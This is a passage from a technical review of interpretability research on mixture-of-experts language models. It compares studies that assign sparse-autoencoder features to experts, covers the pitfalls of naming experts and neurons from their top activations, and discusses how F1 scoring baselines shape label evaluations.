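| Contribution fraction | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Experts 3 and 4 meet the threshold for dominating the feature, and expert 1 narrowly misses it. Expert 4 qualifies despite contributing on only one of the three tokens, so "dominates" is a rather strong word for what the threshold requires.

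### One or two experts for most features

In the real model, experts' contributions to a feature are much more concentrated than the router weights. At layer 30, the largest of a token's eight router weights averages 0.231, while the largest contributor to an active feature supplies an average of 0.512 of the feature's total. The smallest router weight averages 0.074, while the smallest contribution averages 0.005 of the total.

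Some of this concentration comes from sorting. If we draw eight random numbers from the same exponential distribution and divide each by their total, the largest share averages 0.34. The observed 0.512 is well above that, so a real preference seems likely. Removing negative contributions has a limited effect, since it sets only 1.29 of the eight experts to zero on average at this layer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports the result with a different method, tracing how strongly individual neurons influenced the predictions of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts. Within a layer, the Gini coefficient of the experts' influence averaged 0.92. It would have been 0.62 if the eight active experts had shared the influence equally.

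The dominance results look similar at all three of the layers that Zhuo and colleagues studied.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Features with one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Features with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Pairs of experts with no dominated feature in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Variation the SAE leaves unexplained | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

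Zhuo and colleagues compare the 0.2 threshold with an equal share among all 128 experts, which would be only 0.008. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a narrow feature fires on similar tokens and the router sends similar tokens to mostly the same experts. If a feature's tokens always went to the same eight experts and those experts contributed equally, each would have a fraction of 0.125. The largest contributor on a token supplies about half of the total, so an expert can pass 0.2 by being the largest contributor on only two-fifths of a feature's tokens.

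The sets of features that experts dominate are nearly disjoint, but this mostly follows from the small number of dominant experts per feature. At layer 30, an expert dominates about 9,200 features on average. Randomly assigning dominant experts to features, while keeping the numbers in the table, would give two experts' sets an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.002, close to the actual average of 0.0016. The near-disjointness therefore adds little to the first rows of the table.

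It also does not show that experts divide features by meaning. Bistras and Johnson gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small SAE and ran only the SAEs of the experts that the router chose. Together these SAEs explained 51.8% of the variation in the experts' weighted outputs. This fell to 38.7% when they shuffled the pairing of experts and SAEs for every sequence, so the experts' outputs evidently differ in a consistent way.

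Part of the reason may be geometric. Each of these experts has 704 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs can vary in at most a quarter of the possible directions. Knowing which expert ran therefore narrows down the output, regardless of what the expert represents. Bistras and Johnson didn't measure how much of the difference this explains, or test whether the features made sense to people. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* found substantial overlap between experts' directions in six mixture-of-experts architectures.

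### Eleven domains and their subfields

Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to describe the dominated features. For each feature, they gave it the five passages that activated the feature most, five random passages that also activated it, and the tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses. GPT-5.5 then wrote a short description or marked the feature as uninterpretable. They included the random passages because the passages that activate a feature most are often nearly identical, which led GPT-5.5 to describe their wording instead of the feature's general role.

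They did this for up to 2,000 random features from each expert's dominated set at layer 30. They then made a word cloud for each expert, in which a word's weight depends on how often it occurs in the descriptions. GPT-5.5 used each list of words and weights to give the expert a label of at most nine words. It then sorted all 128 labels into 11 groups, having been told to make between 6 and 13, ideally about 10.

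| Domain | Experts | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming |
| Text form | 21 | punctuation and text formatting |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | coordinate and Euclidean geometry |
| Applied science | 18 | biomedical genetics and disease terminology |
| Language | 8 | idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | entertainment media metadata and reviews |
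| Entities and identifiers | 7 | numeric strings and identifiers |
| Safety and advice | 5 | food recipes and ingredient descriptions |
| Commerce | 5 | monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Society and law | 5 | legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | physical geography and weather |

On this account, the layer has several experts for biology rather than one. Six of the applied-science labels are mainly about biology or medicine, including one for genetics, one for anatomy and one for treatment advice. Code is also split among experts, with separate ones for Java, front-end web pages, system administration and the documentation of Python libraries. The groups for text form, language, and entities and identifiers contain 36 of the 128 experts, and these don't have a subject in the usual sense.

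Features can also reveal subjects that a table of tokens would not show. One feature of expert 72 fires only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. A token table would list only the "<=" sign, but the feature's description mentions binary search.

Zhuo and colleagues checked four of the labels by having GPT-5.5 judge whether each sampled feature belonged to the expert's theme. For the Java expert, 86.7% did, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The shares were 78.6% for front-end development and 78.1% for geometry, compared with about 2% to 4% of features from other experts. For arithmetic and polynomials, the share was 59.1%, compared with 6.7%. Differences this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that every expert is a random bundle of features. But these four experts are the paper's showcase examples, and it gives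 no such figures for the other 124.

The overlaps between experts offer a way to check the labels that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. Two randomly chosen experts belong to the same domain 12.8% of the time. This falls to 5.5% among pairs that share no dominated feature and rises to 95% among the 20 pairs with the greatest overlap. Experts that share features also share some of the descriptions behind their labels, so the check isn't completely independent. But even in those 20 pairs, the shared features make up a median of only about 12% of either set, so the shared descriptions can't easily explain the whole pattern.

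Zhuo and colleagues suspect that code and mathematics have so many experts because they made up a large part of Qwen3's training data, though Qwen's developers haven't published the mixture. The SAE's own training data may matter too. A quarter of it was step-by-step reasoning, and an SAE trained on a lot of mathematics will learn more mathematical features, which would make the experts look more mathematical.

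More than a dozen labels in the full list combine subjects with no obvious connection. Expert 72 covers "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 3 covers "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics", and expert 111 covers "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". GPT-5.5 had to put each of these in one domain, so expert 111 counts as computing. The number of mixed experts is probably higher, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to drop minor themes when they didn't fit into nine words.

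### The case for unrelated bundles

Lasy and colleagues expect mixed experts to be the norm. They compare two hypotheses about how a layer fits thousands of narrow topics, such as anatomy or criminal procedure, into a few dozen experts. Under domain specialisation, related topics go to the same expert, which might then handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under superposed specialisation, an expert handles a collection of largely unrelated topics.

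Their first argument for the second hypothesis extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts. Anatomy and surgery often matter to the same token, but anatomy and criminal procedure rarely do, so putting anatomy in the same expert as criminal procedure causes less interference than putting it with surgery.

Keeping related topics together lets them share computation, a benefit the argument leaves out. What an expert stores about the heart may be useful for both anatomy and surgery. Interference should also matter less when an expert has enough neurons to keep its topics apart, and Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a mixture-of-experts model have one main role. So the argument makes mixed experts plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

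The second argument is that load balancing over only a few sequences spreads one subject's tokens over many experts, so each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects. The argument should therefore apply much more to models trained this way than to others.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) offers a partial counterpoint from small artificial models with 100 input features and ten experts. When an expert represented more features separately, the router used it less on arbitrary inputs and more on inputs containing those features. Lasy and colleagues reply that this result concerns the experts' weights, not the router's choices. An expert could represent each of its features separately and still receive unrelated features.

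### How RouterInterp chooses features

To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues first needed to know which features lead the router to choose an expert. Their SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer's attention step, and so describe part of the router's input. They used existing SAEs with 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b and trained their own with 32,768 features for OLMoE.

These features predict routing. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers that used SAE features to predict whether the router would choose each expert had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. When the classifiers could use only one active feature per token, F1 fell to 0.19. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that routing depends on many distinct concepts. It is weak evidence that those concepts are unrelated, because a router that detected biology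 would also have to respond to many features, such as those for cells and enzymes.

For each expert *i*, they define a routing margin:

$$m_i(x) = \text{score}_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

Here *τ*ᵢ is the *k*-th highest score among the other experts, so the router chooses expert *i* when the margin is positive. They estimate how much removing a feature from the hidden state would lower the margin.

In the toy layer, where *k* = 2, expert 3 has a score of 1 and the other experts have scores of 2, 0.5 and −1. The threshold is the second-highest of those other scores, 0.5, so expert 3's margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we ignore the attention step, removing a feature with an activation of 1 and an output vector of (0, 1) changes the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2, 0). Expert 3's score and the threshold both drop to 0, so its margin is 0 and it ties with expert 2. The feature's effect on the margin is therefore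 0.5.

A feature's final score is its average positive effect on tokens that the router sends to the expert, minus its average positive effect on other tokens. The subtraction penalises features that push towards the expert on all tokens. Lasy and colleagues then assign each feature to at most one expert, generally the one where it scores highest, and keep the top features for each expert.

RouterInterp, their method for describing experts, uses 45 features per expert. For each feature, it collects two groups of passages where the feature is active, one where the router chose the expert and one where it did not. For instance, a feature for opening brackets might fire in both Python and ordinary prose. If the router chooses the expert only in Python, its choice depends on the code as well as the bracket. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, reads these groups and writes one description, merging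 groups that show the same pattern. The descriptions predicted routing better than ones based on token counts or on an expert's strongest passages.

A single expert's features can cover unrelated subjects. One randomly selected expert, in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, has features for words for injuries such as "bruised", programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. The description of another feature includes both instructions to C compilers and herbs and spices.

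### The cluster test

Lasy and colleagues also measured how varied each expert's features are. They took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe each one, and converted the descriptions to vectors that reflect their meaning. They then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

They take domain specialisation to predict one cluster per expert, and superposed specialisation to predict close to 20. The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Twenty features placed at random in 50 equal clusters would occupy 16.6 on average, since

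$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The experts are thus more coherent than chance but nowhere near a single cluster. Lasy and colleagues count this as evidence for superposed specialisation.

Requiring a domain expert's features to fall in one cluster is much too strict, however. With 50 clusters, the average cluster covers only 2% of the range of topics, and a domain such as biology or computing would span several. The number of clusters also doesn't show how unevenly the features are distributed among them. An expert with 12 features in one cluster and eight scattered among others is clearly specialised, but it may occupy eight or nine clusters. The table gives the number of clusters we would expect for various hypothetical experts.

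| What the expert's 20 features are about | Expected clusters |
|---|---|
| One narrow theme | 1 |
| 17 about one narrow theme, 3 about anything | 4 |
| 12 about one narrow theme, 8 about anything | 8 |
| Anything within a domain of 11 clusters | 9 |
| Anything within a domain of 15 clusters | 11 |
| Anything at all | 17 |

Computing has 22% of the experts in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would correspond to 11 of the 50 clusters. A computing expert with no narrower focus would therefore occupy about nine clusters, not far below the average of 11. The test rules out experts with one narrow theme, but it can't clearly distinguish a broad domain from a bundle of unrelated topics. Checking whether the 11 clusters are close in meaning would help distinguish the two.

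Still, the test suggests a real contrast with the Qwen showcase experts. If each of their themes fitted into a single cluster, we would expect about four clusters for the Java expert and eight or nine for the expert in arithmetic and polynomials, based on the theme shares above. The averages of around 11 are higher than either. The figure of 16.6 for random features also assumes that all clusters are equally large. If some are much larger, random features would occupy fewer clusters, and the experts would be closer to random than they appear.

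As Lasy and colleagues point out, an expert with a strong link to one topic may still handle many others, just as a high routing rate can go with a low token mix. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) gives an example of such a link from Mixtral, where one expert in layer 15 received 96% of the tokens that activated a feature for grammar and punctuation, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

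### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Zhuo and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 30 of 48 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 of 24; OLMoE, last of 16 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32; 64 |
| What the SAE reads | The layer's output | The residual stream before attention |
| When a feature belongs to an expert | The expert supplies at least 20% of its activation | It pushes the router towards that expert more than towards others |
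| Features examined per expert | Up to 2,000, chosen at random | The top 20 |

Perhaps the most important difference between the two methods is how they weight common and rare features. Zhuo and colleagues count every dominated feature once, no matter how rarely it fires. Lasy and colleagues average a feature's effect over all the tokens sent to the expert, so a feature that rarely fires gets a low score even if its effect is strong when it does.

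An expert might have 1,000 features for Java, each active on one in 10,000 of its tokens, and ten features for punctuation, each active on one in 20. By the first method, 99% of its features are about Java. But an average token activates 0.1 of the Java features and 0.5 of the punctuation features, so Java accounts for only a sixth of the activity. If the features have similar effects when active, the second method would rank all ten punctuation features first. Both results would be accurate, because the first method describes what the expert can do and the second describes what it mostly does.

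The studies also look at different stages of the computation, with one examining what an expert adds and the other why the router chose it. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't, which the experts still process. In six models, information about the text's language and the token's identity was mostly in the second part, especially in the middle layers. So an expert might receive a token for a fairly general reason and then process it using details that didn't affect the router's choice.

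The number of experts probably matters too. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts to cover the same range of topics that Qwen3-30B-A3B divides among 128, so we should expect its experts to mix topics more. Lasy and colleagues mention work in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. OLMoE's last layer is also a poor place to test for domains, because late layers prepare the next token and because the SAE there misses 21.8% of the variation, compared with 0.7% in layer 3.

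Assigning each feature to only one expert may make the experts in the second study look more mixed than they are. If two experts both respond to features for cell biology, those features are listed only under the expert with slightly higher scores, and the other expert's list is made up of other features. Zhuo and colleagues allowed several experts to dominate the same feature, and found that neighbouring experts in the same domain share some features.

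The labeling procedures also differ, and the Qwen study's will tend to produce single subjects while RouterInterp's will tend to produce lists. The Qwen study gave GPT-5.5 only a list of words and asked it to look for what sets an expert apart from the others. A list dominated by "Java" and "Android" leads to a tidy label even if a third of the features are about other things. RouterInterp gives Claude examples already grouped by feature and tells it not to drop any distinct pattern, however minor.

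Ye and colleagues studied both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B and describe single experts as polysemantic in general, so differences in models and layers can't explain everything. They argue that researchers should instead look at paths, the sequences of top-choice experts that tokens pass through in successive layers. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that followed the same path through layers 8 to 16 tended to have related meanings. For example, English and Chinese words for exhibitions shared one path.

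Paths may look coherent partly because there are so many of them. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths for the 10 million tokens in the sample, so any group that shares a path is likely to be small and its tokens very similar. Ye and colleagues have a better argument, based on grouping tokens separately by the part of the hidden state that affects routing and the part that does not. Groups based on the first part had 4.3 different tokens among every ten sampled. Groups based on the second had 1.1, and nearly all of them were one word repeated. Routing therefore seems to bring together different words with a similar role. This fits the idea that each expert handles a mix of tokens but a combination of experts is specific.

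Researchers could settle the disagreement directly by applying both methods to the same layer of the same model. They could run the cluster test on random features from each expert's dominated set, and again on the same features weighted by how often they fire. If the Java expert still appeared to specialize in Java under both, the evidence for the domain view would be much stronger.

### Specialisation over the course of training

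Researchers can also use SAE features to track specialisation during training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses SAE features to measure how much a model's experts specialise by meaning. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improved. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal level.

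That is possible, but a pattern across checkpoints doesn't show that more specialisation would make a model worse, because many other things change during training. EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model trained alongside it, which is somewhat better evidence that specialisation reduces performance.

*Output Dilution* (2026) found no such rise and fall for moral content. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect moral content in text from each expert's activity at 11 checkpoints of OLMoE. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.4% of training, the probes in the best layer already averaged 92.1% accuracy. The experts were almost equally informative at every checkpoint, and their ranking kept changing, so no stable "moral expert" emerged. But a probe detects whether information is present, and every expert in a layer processes the same residual stream, so all of them could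 carry traces of moral content even if only a few used it.

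## Where names taken from top activations mislead

Researchers mostly name experts from a few dozen tokens or passages at the top of a ranking. Some of these names hold up well, but the method fails in several ways. Most of these failures also affect names for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, and some of the clearest cases come from older work on neurons, including those in image models.

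### Rare tokens come first

OLMoE's token table ranks tokens by the share of their occurrences that go to an expert, which favours rare tokens. Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens through one of OLMoE's layers and counts only the first-choice expert for each token, so that the average expert receives 15,625 tokens. If twenty rare tokens occur ten times each and always go to one such expert, they would fill the top of its list with scores of 100% but make up only 1.3% of its tokens. If "the" occurs 50,000 times and goes to the same expert 3% of the time, it would rank far below them with a score of 3%, even though it makes up almost 10% of the expert's tokens.

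Small samples also produce extreme scores by chance. One remedy is to rank tokens by a cautious estimate of the share of their occurrences that go to the expert. A token that went there ten times out of ten might have a long-run share of only 74%, since that share would still produce ten out of ten about one time in 20. For a token that went there 900 times out of 1,000, the equivalent estimate is about 88%, so it would rank higher. Rare tokens can still rank high, so the table also needs a column showing what share of the expert's tokens each entry makes up.

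### Medicine or spam

A list of top tokens can also suggest a plausible theme that is probably wrong. In the table for OLMoE's layer 7, the top tokens for expert 0 include "icillin", "agra", "pills", "mg" and "generic", which on their own suggest a medicine expert. But the same list includes "login", "password", "Essay", "Content" and "uk", and none of its 15 tokens is a word like "patient" or "surgery".

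"Web spam" seems to fit better. "agra" is presumably the end of "Viagra". The expert's second list, of tokens the model predicts will come next, includes "pharmacy" as well as "vi", "sil" and "xen", which could begin Viagra, sildenafil (the drug's generic name) and Xenical, a weight-loss drug. Spam sites have advertised such drugs for decades, and spam often advertises essay-writing services too. The text came from the web crawl C4, where many mentions of pills are probably advertisements.

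This is only an interpretation of the table, and the OLMoE paper doesn't propose it. Using other text, Herbst and colleagues obtained a label for the same expert that describes technical metadata, which matches neither theme. The lists can't show whether the expert handles medicine or spam, because a subject and a type of document often share vocabulary. The router should also choose the expert for "icillin" in a hospital guideline if it handles medicine, and for casino adverts if it handles spam.

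### Further down the ranking

A unit can have one role when it is strongly active and another when it is weakly active. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divided each neuron's activation range in an image model into eight equal-width bands and checked which kinds of image fell into each. The images that activated neuron 136 most strongly showed snow, but those that activated it less strongly showed dogs. Existing labelling methods described only the snow. Far more images fell into the lower bands than the upper ones, so the neuron may well have responded to dogs more often than to snow.

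*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) also found that descriptions of its most interpretable neurons fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the descriptions. Descriptions of colours fitted these images better than descriptions of more complex concepts did.

A mismatch lower in the ranking can come from a shortage of matching images rather than a second role for the neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* notes that its image collection contained few examples of each complex concept. Once the snow images run out, the next images in the ranking have to show something else. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) offers somewhat better evidence for distinct roles. It compared high and low ranges of activation that covered equal shares of the data, and the two still produced different kinds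 of label.

Herbst and colleagues labeled experts from an even smaller share of passages, the top 0.06%, so the labels could entirely omit a role that is common but has a weaker effect on each token.

The remedy is to sample across activation levels. A researcher can sort an expert's tokens into bands by the size of the expert's contribution, draw the same number from each band, and describe each band separately. Reporting the number of tokens in each band and the band's share of the total contribution also helps. Zhuo and colleagues did part of this by adding random passages to the top ones for each feature.

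### One neuron in three corpora

The choice of text can change the name completely. In the best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an older language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the final hidden state, not a unit inside a feed-forward network.

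For each neuron, the study looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about what songs mean. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection on its own would have suggested a different name for the neuron, and each name would have seemed clear and convincing.

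Bolukbasi and colleagues then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. The annotators didn't know whether a set came from the top of a ranking. Some sets came from random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
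| Top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they found in the top sentences weren't just imagined. But random directions produced such patterns as often as neurons did. A pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent anything in particular. The neurons also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

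The main explanation is that similar sentences have similar hidden states. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. In one collection, questions about songs are near (3, 1) and questions about maths are near (1, 3). In another, dated events are near (3, −2) and geography is near (0, −3). Ranking sentences by the first number puts songs at the top in one collection and dated events at the top in the other. Ranking them by an arbitrary mixture, 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, puts maths at the top in one and dated events in the other. Each ranking puts a single topic at the top because the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences.

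Merging the collections wouldn't solve this. If the dated events were near (4, −2), they would fill the top of the list when the merged collection was ranked by the first number, and the songs would not appear there. Ranking each collection separately and comparing the results is better.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some relationships that held in all four collections. They tested whether the frequency of common tokens rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend in any one collection, but only 1.9% did so in all four.

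The illusion may be weaker for experts and for neurons inside feed-forward networks, whose roles seem more distinct than those of entries in the hidden state. The two sets of names for OLMoE's layer 7 came from different text but mostly agreed where the first lists were easy to read, which is somewhat reassuring.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) also found that descriptions of features depend on the text used to produce them. Descriptions based on 2.3 billion tokens gave better results than those based on 24 million. Adding tokens derived from the model's weights made the descriptions less sensitive to the choice of text.

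### Good labels from random networks

Later studies have extended the random-direction control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of dense language models, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many cases, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

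The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still processes the same token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word, and a label that names the word will score well. But features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, and the average score doesn't reflect this difference.

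*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, reports a similar result from Korznikov and colleagues. They kept parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. Its labels scored 0.87, and those of a fully trained SAE scored 0.90. But the survey also describes an experiment on a specific behaviour in GPT-2, in which an SAE with a frozen random decoder was much worse at controlling the model. SAEs with high label scores can therefore differ greatly in what their features do.

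An untrained mixture-of-experts model would probably also produce tidy token lists. Before training, a token's hidden state in the early layers depends mostly on the token itself, so even a random router would tend to send "pills" to the same experts. Labelling the experts of an untrained copy would show how much of a label's score comes from training.

### What an F1 score depends on

A label's score depends on the test passages as well as on the label. If a share *p* of the passages belongs to the expert, a scorer that accepts every passage has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1. Its F1 is therefore

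$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The test by Herbst and colleagues uses ten positive and ten negative passages, so *p* is 0.5 and this baseline is 0.67. If only 15% of the passages were positive, the baseline would fall to 0.26.

The balance of positives and negatives also affects the F1 scores of useful labels. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 90% of an expert's passages and 20% of the others. With ten of each, the scorer accepts an average of nine positives and two negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.86. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it accepts an average of 13.5 positives and 17 negatives, and F1 falls to 0.59, even though the label is just as informative.

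Lasy and colleagues used the second balance to compare several kinds of label. Each positive passage contained at least one token that the router had sent to the expert, and they highlighted those tokens. Negative passages contained no such tokens, so they highlighted random ones instead. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then rated how well the highlighted tokens matched the label, from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counted as acceptance. Tokens that shared only a word or a broad subject with the label got a 1.

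They tested RouterInterp's descriptions, which cover up to 45 features per expert, and new labels they made with the ranking method and prompt of Herbst and colleagues. They also tested plain lists of the 100 tokens each expert received most often. With these lists, they accepted a passage if any highlighted token was on the list. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Type of label | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
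|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Short label from the strongest passages | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Accepting every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, the short labels did worse than the token lists. Lasy and colleagues found that 19% of the labels were too narrow and scored exactly zero. Without those labels, the average score would be about 0.38, the same as on gpt-oss-20b.

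A label can score zero without being false. If a label correctly describes 5% of the passages in which the router chooses an expert, there is a 46% chance that none of 15 random positive passages will match it. The label for the role-playing game expert could score zero for this reason and still be right about where the expert has its strongest effect.

The main defence of the original scores is that the two studies tested different things. Herbst and colleagues tested whether a label describes the passages where an expert changes the hidden state most, whereas Lasy and colleagues tested whether it predicts the router's choices on ordinary text, including tokens where the expert may add very little. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable and that the earlier scoring allowed rougher matches.

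Still, the change in balance alone can't explain the drop from above 0.8 to 0.3 or 0.4. The scorer could reach 0.8 in the first test by accepting all ten positives and five of the ten negatives. If it accepted the same proportions in the second test, F1 would be 0.41, and any other way of reaching 0.8 in the first test would give a higher score in the second. The averages for the short labels are below this minimum. Either the labels fit ordinary passages less well than top-ranked ones, or the second scorer was stricter, and probably both.

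Part of RouterInterp's advantage also comes from its longer descriptions. The short labels have at most 12 words, while a RouterInterp description can fill a paragraph. Raising the number of features from 25 to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and improved the score by roughly 0.03. The descriptions are still far from complete. With one of the two SAEs used for gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47. Average recall was 0.64, so the scorer missed about a third of the passages that involved the expert.

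The scorer itself seems adequate. In a check on 150 passages, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Testing a label in both directions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a harder test to the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 labels with original scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label described that text.

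The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The original scores for these 300 labels were almost unrelated to the new ones (correlation −0.1).

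The original scores could be so high because each relied on only ten passages, five from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five will is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score despite being half wrong.

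The researchers also tested whether neurons influence the model's output in the way their labels suggest. For example, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, groups of neurons they chose by label had about as much effect as random groups. Groups they chose by how closely activation tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the labels were part of the problem.

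Loosely worded labels are hard to prove wrong unless someone decides in advance what they cover. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". One of these was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on pasta.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for scoring methods that detect overly broad or overly narrow labels. Their example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

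| Label | Share of firing pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that make the neuron fire | Overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires for pictures of pets and nothing else, the usual check of top examples can't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", because every picture that makes the neuron fire fits both. Checking only pictures that fit the label can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", since the neuron fires for all pets, including dogs. The Jaccard overlap between the pictures that make the neuron fire and those that fit the label distinguishes all three labels.

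Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. One removed half of a correct concept's examples at random, the other added extra examples, and both checked whether the score fell. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed both tests: F1, Jaccard overlap, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Methods that combined top and random passages failed. F1 is therefore a reasonable choice for experts, but using it doesn't fix a sample whose positive passages all come from the top of the ranking.

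### Checks for a sound label

To defend "web spam" as the label for OLMoE's expert 0, a researcher should show passages from several levels of activation and from at least two corpora, with each corpus ranked separately. The researcher should also report what share of the expert's tokens comes from each kind of text. If only 5% come from spam, the label might describe the expert's strongest effect but not most of the text it processes.

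The label should then predict the router's choices on new text. The researcher could write casino adverts and fake login pages and check whether the router chooses the expert for them. They could also take random tokens that the expert has processed and count how many come from spam. The most useful negative examples are near misses, such as "icillin" in a clinical guideline or "password" in a software manual. If the router chooses the expert as often for these as for spam, the expert probably responds to vocabulary rather than to spam.

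The researcher should report precision and recall separately, along with the share of positive passages. They should also score baselines on the same passages, including accepting every passage, matching a plain token list, and using the label of another expert in the same layer. A label that barely beats these baselines adds little, even if it sounds convincing.

Herbst and colleagues recommend treating expert labels as tentative summaries and checking them by testing the experts on unfamiliar kinds of text and by removing experts from the model. Removing expert 0 should make the model noticeably worse at predicting spam but have much less effect on medical papers.

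## What happens when named experts are removed or strengthened

Researchers remove or strengthen an expert, leave the rest of the model unchanged and measure what happens to the output. This tests whether the model depends on the expert, which counts and labels don't show.

A researcher can remove an expert either by setting its output to zero, so that one fewer expert contributes to the token, or by barring the router from choosing it, so that the next expert in the ranking takes its place. In the toy layer from the first section, zeroing expert 3 leaves only expert 1's small contribution, while barring expert 3 brings in expert 2, which might do the same job well enough. Zeroing measures how much the model relies on the expert's output, while barring also tests whether other experts can make up for its absence.

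### What a fair test needs

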